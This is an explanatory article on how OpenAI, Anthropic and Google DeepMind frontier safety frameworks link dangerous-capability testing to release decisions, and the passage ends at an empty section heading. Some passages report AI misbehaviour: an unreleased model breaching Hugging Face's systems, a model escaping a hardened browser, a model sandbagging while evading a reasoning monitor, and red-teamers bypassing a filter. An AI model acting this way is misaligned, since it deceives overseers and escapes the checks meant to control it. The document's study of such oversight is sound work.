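# How frontier AI safety frameworks tie pre-deployment testing to release decisions

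## What frontier safety frameworks are and the steps from test to release

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The basic idea in each is that the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and the results determine which protections the model needs before people outside the company can use it.

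Frontier safety frameworks address harms far larger than the everyday failures of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figures and uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst potential outcomes of advanced AI, such as threats to human existence. Both documents cover biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research itself. OpenAI also tracks cyberattacks. Anthropic separately lists AI systems that people rely on heavily inside an AI company or a government and that could sabotage work there. Other company policies cover matters such as bias and political persuasion.

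OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track largely explain why companies test frontier models before release, rather than releasing them and fixing faults after accidents, as software companies usually do. The harm an ability could cause must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A company facing such a harm has no past accidents to learn from and must prevent the first one. Some releases are also irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone who downloads them may be able to remove the safeguards.

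A model can also do damage before its release. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). External deployment means making a model available outside the company, and internal deployment means using it inside the company. Most rules on testing concern external deployment.

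### Origins and versions

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it proposed that each developer state which abilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would stop building stronger models until those protections improved. METR called such a statement a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still credits the proposal.

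Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework on September 19, 2023. Its central promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated, was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptably low. On December 18, OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It would rate each model both with and without protective measures, and could release only a model that scored medium or lower with the measures in place.

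Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* followed on May 17, 2024. The company traced the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and identified the minimum capability each path required, which it called a Critical Capability Level. If a model approached one of these levels before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further work or add other precautions. The company described the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it running by early 2025.

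Days later, at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, committed to publishing frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies' frameworks look alike partly because the companies borrowed from one another. OpenAI based its criteria for deciding which abilities to track partly on Meta's framework, and its internal reports on abilities and safeguards are similar to Anthropic's.

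All of these frameworks have been revised. Google DeepMind lists four versions up to April 2026. Anthropic has published nine, counting those in the version history in Anthropic (2026) and the later July 2026 edition. Its February 2026 rewrite changed how far the policy binds the company. OpenAI replaced its beta version in April 2025 and dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks. A promise that a company made in 2023 may therefore no longer be in force, so any statement about what a framework requires needs to give the version number.

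### Ability and risk

OpenAI's 2025 revision also separated a model's capability from its risk, which the beta version had treated as the same thing. Capability is what the model can do when someone draws out its full ability. Risk is the chance and scale of harm once particular people can use the model under particular protections. For example, if a company first offers a model through a monitored service that blocks dangerous requests and then publishes its weights for anyone to download, the model's risk changes even though its capability stays the same.

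OpenAI's 2023 scale measured risk, so safeguards could lower a model's score. The 2025 thresholds measure only capability, so safeguards don't affect whether a model reaches one, but OpenAI may still release the model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

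The distinction matters because low capability is itself an argument for safety. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters who uses it or how well its filters work. In April 2025, OpenAI could still say that its models had been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because their capabilities were limited. By September 3, 2026, that argument no longer worked, at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The case for releasing a model that capable rests on its safeguards.

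### From threat model to publication

The company starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It covers who would act, what stops them today and what the model would supply. From this the company derives a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would make the harm a practical possibility. In a typical example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "novices", people with only basic technical training in a relevant field, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat.

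Nobody can test for that directly without helping a novice to make a weapon. The capability test, or pre-deployment evaluation, therefore relies on stand-ins, such as questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, or tasks like ordering materials online. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance which scores will count as a warning. Slower tests can follow, including laboratory studies and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

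At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can help rule this out, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed the threshold only because it could not show that the model had not. If the group concludes that the model is below the threshold, it can recommend no further action.

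If the model is above the threshold, the company needs safeguards to prevent or limit harm. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting access to trusted users and protecting the weights from theft. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own. OpenAI then estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's capability, the threat model, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that other companies' models already create.

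The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In the last step, the developer publishes its findings, usually in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its test results and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models and whether their benefits justify it. The chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) starts from a threat model, then uses eight numbered claims about what the company's models can do, how they tend to behave and what would contain them to reach an overall assessment of risk.

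A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how the steps fit together under OpenAI's rules. The company plans to sell access to Heron through an online service. Its threat model concerns a small group with some training in biology who want to grow a known pathogen but keep failing at the laboratory work. Heron scores 71% on an automated troubleshooting test, above the company's warning level of 60%, so the Safety Advisory Group asks for more evidence. Outside biologists disagree about how much Heron would help a beginner. Because the advisory group cannot rule out High capability, it treats the model as High. Engineers train Heron to refuse such requests and add a filter that scans conversations, but hired attackers soon find a wording that gets past the filter. The advisory group judges the residual risk too great. After repairs, the attackers try again and extract only fragments of useful information,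 so the advisory group recommends release and the leadership agrees. The system card reports the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. Two months later, the company wants to let customers fine-tune Heron (train it further on their own data). Fine-tuning could undo the refusals, so the earlier assessment of the safeguards no longer applies and the company must review the risk again, even though Heron itself is no more capable.

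In practice, the steps don't always happen in order. OpenAI, for example, starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has.

### The current documents, and why OpenAI has two

The table lists the latest versions of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For the other four companies, it lists the first versions, which they published for the Paris summit.

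| Company | Document | Version and date | Legal purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | None; sets out the company's own practice |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Meets duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Voluntary, though it may meet some legal requirements; separate documents cover the rest |
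| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Company protocol, used alongside Google's AI Principles |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | First version, February 2025 | Voluntary at publication; Seoul commitments |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | First version, February 2025 | Voluntary at publication; Seoul commitments |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First version, February 2025 | Voluntary at publication; Seoul commitments |
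| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft, February 2025 | Voluntary at publication; Seoul commitments |

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists because of new law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for a written framework. The document is the framework California requires and a public summary of the EU one. Announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic similarly calls its own policy voluntary and addresses statutory definitions elsewhere.

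OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps heavily with its Preparedness Framework. For biological, chemical and cyber threats, the upper two of its three tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, and OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller harms, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's "thousands". OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law, and in some respects it is, since it does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

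The legal document also covers more kinds of harm. It includes a broad category for loss of control over a model, and it brings back persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI has not yet developed tiers for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand, so the steps from test to release do not really apply here.

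The Preparedness Framework is due for replacement. When OpenAI wrote the 2025 version, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the text before it had one. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and it had not yet revised the framework. Axios reported the same day that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026.

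## The capability thresholds that test results are compared with

Test scores are hard to interpret without capability thresholds to compare them with, so the wording of the thresholds matters. OpenAI still uses its wording from April 2025. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, the company assessed its newest models against the High and Critical levels in the same three areas as before.

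### How the companies derive a threshold

OpenAI first decides which abilities need a threshold. As described above, it requires the harm to be new and either immediate or beyond remedy. The harm must also be severe, there must be a plausible causal path from the ability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.

An ability that fails one of these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm becomes a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without giving it a High or Critical level. The five Research Categories include acting for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. Because the criteria require an ability to be measurable, even a very dangerous one can go without a threshold if nobody yet knows how to test for it.

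For an ability that qualifies, OpenAI looks at what currently stops people from causing the harm. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles to making a known biological weapon is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge gained by doing the work. For an expert who wants to make a new weapon, the obstacles include coming up with the idea and designing the pathogen. The two biological thresholds match these two situations.

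Google DeepMind still starts from the main paths to severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need for such a path. For example, if a group could already choose a pathogen, buy the materials and release the result, but could not grow the pathogen, the minimal set would be the ability to help grow it. A model without that ability would fall below the threshold even if it knew everything else about virology.

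Google considers a model that reaches no threshold safe enough to develop and deploy, because such a model should lack the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require. This reasoning holds only if Google has found all the main paths to harm. The company continues to look for new areas of risk, but its thresholds don't cover paths that nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's policy has no comparable procedure and leaves the criteria for choosing threats to its Risk Reports. Its thresholds also differ in that they determine when recommendations for the whole industry apply. The policy recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophe will not follow. Beside each recommendation, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself.

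### The wording of the thresholds

The table covers the three areas OpenAI tracks, with the decisive phrases in quotation marks. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below its CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. "Uplift" means the extra ability a model gives its user.

| Area | Threshold | Ability that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, High | Gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
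| | OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| | Google, TCL | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that creates a "material risk" of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" |
| | Google, CCL | Gives the same kinds of actors uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
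| | Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
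| | OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or invents and carries out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal |
| | Google, CCL | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| | Anthropic | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
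| | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research, as shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a new model generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| | Google, CCL for acceleration | Has sped up AI development so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| | Google, CCL for automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |
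| | Anthropic | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress |

### Biological and chemical weapons

"Counterfactual" assistance is help that lets a person do more than they could have done anyway. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons. A fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find an improvement large enough to reach the threshold, even if ten releases had turned a poor assistant into an expert one.

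The companies' thresholds also describe different people. OpenAI's novice has basic training in a relevant field, and Anthropic gives someone with an undergraduate science degree as an example. Google describes people by their resources, so its threshold could include a skilled virologist with little money, whom OpenAI's High level would exclude. OpenAI's threshold requires only that novices can create a known threat, whereas Anthropic's also includes using the weapon.

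At the upper level, OpenAI compares the new threat to a "Class A" agent, a US public health category for pathogens that spread easily and kill a large share of those infected. It estimates that such a threat could cause millions of deaths. Anthropic describes a team that has millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates but would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With the model in that specialist's place, the team could design and spread a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Google has no separate level for novel weapons.

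### Cyberattack

A model at OpenAI's High level can do the skilled work that now limits how many cyberattacks an attacker can run, which removes that limit. The Critical level concerns the quality of attacks. It covers "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and attack strategies that nobody has used before.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level in the 2025 text vague and objects to its reliance on automation, since AI might make human attackers far more effective before it could replace them. OpenAI's later legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, supports this objection by placing a model that gives "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" with known methods in the lowest of three tiers. Under Google's wording, enough help with a high-impact attack meets the threshold whether or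 not a person carries out the attack. The critique also describes misuse as a relatively low-stakes problem for models offered as an online service, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model.

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model broke out of a hardened web browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded from these and other tests that Astra met the threshold, but did not specify how many systems would count as "many" in the threshold's wording.

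### Automated AI research

Faster AI research harms nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks it because new abilities and their risks could appear faster than the company's oversight could catch them. Astra fell below OpenAI's High level for this category in September, but OpenAI placed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High in November, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

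Most of the numbers in the thresholds are in this area, and they differ widely. Anthropic illustrates its doubling with a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical measure of one-fifth the time corresponds to five times the normal pace. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, that would bring five ninefold gains in a year, or about 59,000-fold. A laboratory moving at three times its normal pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and remain well short of this OpenAI measure, although it might still reach Critical by building a superhuman research agent.

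The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI uses the pace of 2024. Anthropic uses the fastest pace without much help from AI that it has seen over at least three model generations. It also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling and that the trend point to further acceleration. In July 2026 it settled a disputed case by deciding that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic had already revised this threshold in April and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

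Google's acceleration level depends on what a model "has been used" to do, so Google can confirm that a model has reached it only after the speed-up has happened. OpenAI calls its own one-fifth measure a "lagging indicator". Google's automation level depends on what a model could do. It is stricter about cost than Anthropic's threshold but requires the model to do less, since replacing any one team is easier than replacing a whole research staff.

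### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework refers to "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times higher in lives and 200 times higher in money.

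Another difference is that only the legal document's definition refers to a single incident. A long campaign of online thefts totaling $300 billion would be severe under the Preparedness Framework, even if no single theft reached the legal document's $1 billion threshold.

The lower bar does not bring lower capability thresholds with it, since Tiers 2 and 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework, as noted earlier, closely follow High and Critical. Tier 1, which OpenAI uses for less capable models, can include a model that gives step-by-step laboratory instructions with specific parameters and troubleshoots common failures unprompted. Tier 2 begins when the help resembles a conversation with an expert and lets a non-specialist solve problems successfully. OpenAI's harm figures therefore help determine which dangers it covers, but not the point at which a model becomes too capable.

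Google gives no figures. When it revised its framework in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous measures. Yet in the 2026 version, the biological TCL and CCL differ mainly in the words "severe" and "significant", and the glossary gives no number for either. A member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, made this criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and asked the company to explain how the two levels differ in practice. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, and its comparison with COVID-19 applies only to novel weapons.

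### Manipulation, nuclear weapons and loss of control

Only Google has a written threshold for manipulation. It covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with expected harm at severe scale, and Google calls it exploratory. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. OpenAI's original Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, and it is hard to see why such an ability could not cause severe harm. Mowshowitz agreed that society would have to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI.

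A better argument for OpenAI's decision is that manipulation works slowly and leaves time for a remedy, so it would not meet OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. Google also says that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself, but it keeps the threshold and treats these points as reasons against very costly security.

Google's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction cover nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI made these weapons a Research Category because building a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and fissile material, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes them in the general category, but the upper two tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological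 and nuclear weapons together, while version 3.4 has thresholds only for chemical and biological ones. A model that helped a small group build a radiological weapon could therefore reach a specific threshold only at Google.

All three companies address loss of control, in different ways. Google has a TCL for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so uncertainty alone is enough to cross the threshold. The GovAI critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right, but finds it vague because Google does not explain which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

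OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for loss of control apart from its thresholds for AI research. The Frontier Governance Framework has three loss-of-control tiers, which OpenAI describes as largely exploratory. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across "a variety of evaluation methods". A Tier 3 model outperforms the world's leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

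Astra's results show how hard the Tier 2 wording is to apply. When OpenAI told the model to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions and none on a set of coding tasks. But Astra could not conceal work on difficult mathematics problems from a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions. OpenAI has not said how often a model must evade monitoring, or by how many methods, to count as reliable at it.

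Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. A model could therefore cross it without becoming more capable, if a company gave it more access.

### Applying the wording to a test result

Suppose a company recruits 200 people with basic biology training to try to grow a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Half of them work with textbooks and a search engine, and 10% of that group succeed. The other half also have a new model, and 30% of them succeed.

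The participants fit OpenAI's description of novices, and the trial's comparison is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The model tripled their success rate, though 70% still failed. OpenAI has no figure for how much help counts as "meaningful". Its High level also requires that novices become able to create a threat, and growing a virus is only part of that. If a weapon took five independent steps of this difficulty, the chance of completing them all would rise 243-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 400. If the other four steps were easy, the chance would rise from 10% to 30%. The trial alone does not show which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI might well treat the model as High because it could not rule the level out, but that decision would rest on caution rather than on the definition. The trial gives no evidence that the model reaches the Critical level, because the participants were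 novices who did the laboratory work themselves.

Google's wording calls for an estimate of expected harm. Suppose ten groups each attempt the five-step weapon, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model would then add about 0.024 expected successful attacks, or roughly 240 expected deaths. Google doesn't specify whether "severe scale" refers to the deaths from one successful attack or to the expected total, or how many deaths would qualify. The 10,000 deaths from one attack would presumably qualify for the CCL, but an expected total of 240 might fall short, and the lower TCL might apply instead.

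Under Anthropic's policy, the participants again fit the description. The result is also statistically significant, since chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand trials. This makes it likely that the effect is real, but it does not establish that the model can "significantly help" someone to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic does not specify how large an effect would be enough to establish that. On this evidence, the model clearly falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

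### Why the companies use so few numbers

A company could remove some of this doubt by writing, for example, that a model reaches the threshold once it doubles the share of novices who complete every step. Anthropic once had more rules like this. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer as well, because it judged the science too immature to support a precise figure.

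Google argues that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" so that it can consider, among other things, how sound a test's method was.

Tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it used to check Astra for High biological capability, because they may have become too easy for models. These tests have numerical warning levels. For example, the level on a set of 322 virology questions is 31%, an estimate of what a strong expert would score. But the test uses written questions, so it doesn't measure what a novice could do in a laboratory.

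The companies' reasons for keeping test scores out of a long-lived policy are strong, but they are weaker reasons for leaving out the size of the effect that matters. A statement about how many novices can complete a task still applies when a test becomes too easy. Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of research is a number of this kind, and Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. The main difficulty is measuring the effect, because nobody can safely run the whole path to a weapon as an experiment. The company would have to estimate the outcome from partial tests, and that estimate would still depend heavily on judgment.

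Anthropic acknowledges that its flexible approach has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties with authority over all the leading developers decide which safety arguments are good enough. It suggests that until such bodies exist, independent auditors or standards organizations could review the arguments on a voluntary basis.

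## Which models must be tested, and when

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests a model against it. During training, a company saves many copies of a model, called checkpoints, and after release it adds updates, smaller variants and new features. Running every dangerous-capability test on all of these would be impractical, so each company has a rule for choosing which to test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie testing to particular releases, while Anthropic's policy ties it mainly to the calendar.

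### OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a deployment that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if the company has not already dealt with the risks at that threshold. The rule comes down to three questions:

1. Is OpenAI planning a new deployment or a change to an existing one? If not, the framework applies only when OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development. OpenAI then chooses a checkpoint to test.
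2. Is there a plausible chance that the model will reach High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas? If not, the framework requires no tests.
3. Does an existing Safeguards Report, the internal document on OpenAI's protections, already address the risks at that level? If so, the deployment falls outside the framework. If not, the model must go through OpenAI's automated tests before deployment.

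If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

To answer the second question, OpenAI has to estimate a model's abilities before deciding whether to measure them. The framework gives four examples that reduce the guesswork. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. The third example is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding a major feature, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The fourth is an update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that is unexpectedly and significantly more capable.

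The first example also closes a loophole in the third question, which on its own would let a new flagship model skip the tests if its dangers matched those of a model OpenAI had already secured.

Smaller variants are usually exempt. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision, to make it cheaper to run) from a model below the High level, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is sensible for a compressed copy of a harmless model, but OpenAI's leading models are no longer below High. GPT-6 Astra is at Critical in cybersecurity, so a small model distilled from it is not exempt. Whether OpenAI must test that small model may depend on how much Astra's Safeguards Report already covers.

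The Frontier Governance Framework adds a timetable for the period after release. For its most capable models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on each model's risks. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects the risk has changed, but it does not commit to doing so each time.

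### Google DeepMind

Google calls its full round of testing a critical capability assessment. Google decides whether a model needs one roughly as follows:

1. Is it a frontier model, with general abilities near or above those of Google's other models? If not, Google may still run a short check on whether the model needs the full assessment.
2. Is this the model's first release to anyone outside Google? If so, the full assessment comes first, with an exception for low-risk releases.
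3. If it is a later version, does it have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance? If not, it needs no new assessment.
4. Could the improvement materially undermine Google's reasons for accepting the model's risks? If so, Google repeats the full assessment.

To answer the third question, Google examines various checkpoints after each round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. It considers the model's size and origin, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. To answer the fourth, Google may run lightweight versions of its dangerous-capability tests, which give it a rough measurement of the model's abilities before full testing, so it doesn't have to guess at them.

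Google compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, so small improvements between assessments add up. If five updates in a row each raised performance by 4%, none might look material compared with the one before, but the fifth would be about 22% better than the last fully assessed version. OpenAI doesn't specify a point of comparison in its example about updates.

Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, even if the product names differ. A product with a new name and number could therefore go through the two-part test for updates rather than the automatic assessment for new models.

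Under the exception for low-risk releases, Google can skip the full assessment for a small, private release, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body decides that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the thresholds. In effect, Google relies on the limits of the release to keep the risk acceptable. Such a release needs to be small as well as private. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards that involved only contractors but far more chats than a handful of testers would produce.

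Google's rule is weakest for models that stay inside the company. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches certain thresholds, but the only fixed deadline for checking this is the first external release. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier, though the rule does not require it to.

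### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy specifies what the company must publish about its models' risks, and testing comes in as part of the evidence. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Two questions determine whether a report must include a model:

1. Was the model publicly available on the coverage date? If so, the report covers it.
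2. If only Anthropic was using it, could it pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports? If so, the report covers it too. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically.

Two further questions apply between reports:

1. Is Anthropic publicly deploying a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public? If so, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks when it deploys it.
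2. Has Anthropic determined that an internal model could pose misalignment or research risks significantly greater than those it has publicly analyzed? If so, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

A rule that applied only to public releases would have missed Model 2, an unreleased system included in the August 2026 report. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

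The policy does not explicitly require tests before every release of a public model, but Anthropic runs them anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes tests under the policy, even though the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 under the policy, although its *System Card* (2026) of July 24 ranks the model no higher overall than the existing Fable 5. It tested Mythos 5.1 under both the policy and its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with legal duties. Anthropic's practice is therefore stricter than its voluntary policy, but the company could change the practice without amending the policy.

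Earlier versions of the policy had firmer triggers for testing. At first, Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability). It then changed the trigger to a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, but version 3.4 contains neither number.

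Reports on a fixed schedule can miss new models when models change quickly. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with a coverage date of July 15, the earliest the policy allowed. It released Opus 5 between those dates, so the report did not have to cover the model, even though customers had been using it for three weeks by publication. Mowshowitz considered a gap of this length reasonable a year earlier but long by 2026. Outside evaluation took longer, with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appearing on November 5, 113 days after the coverage date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

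### Three cases under the three rules

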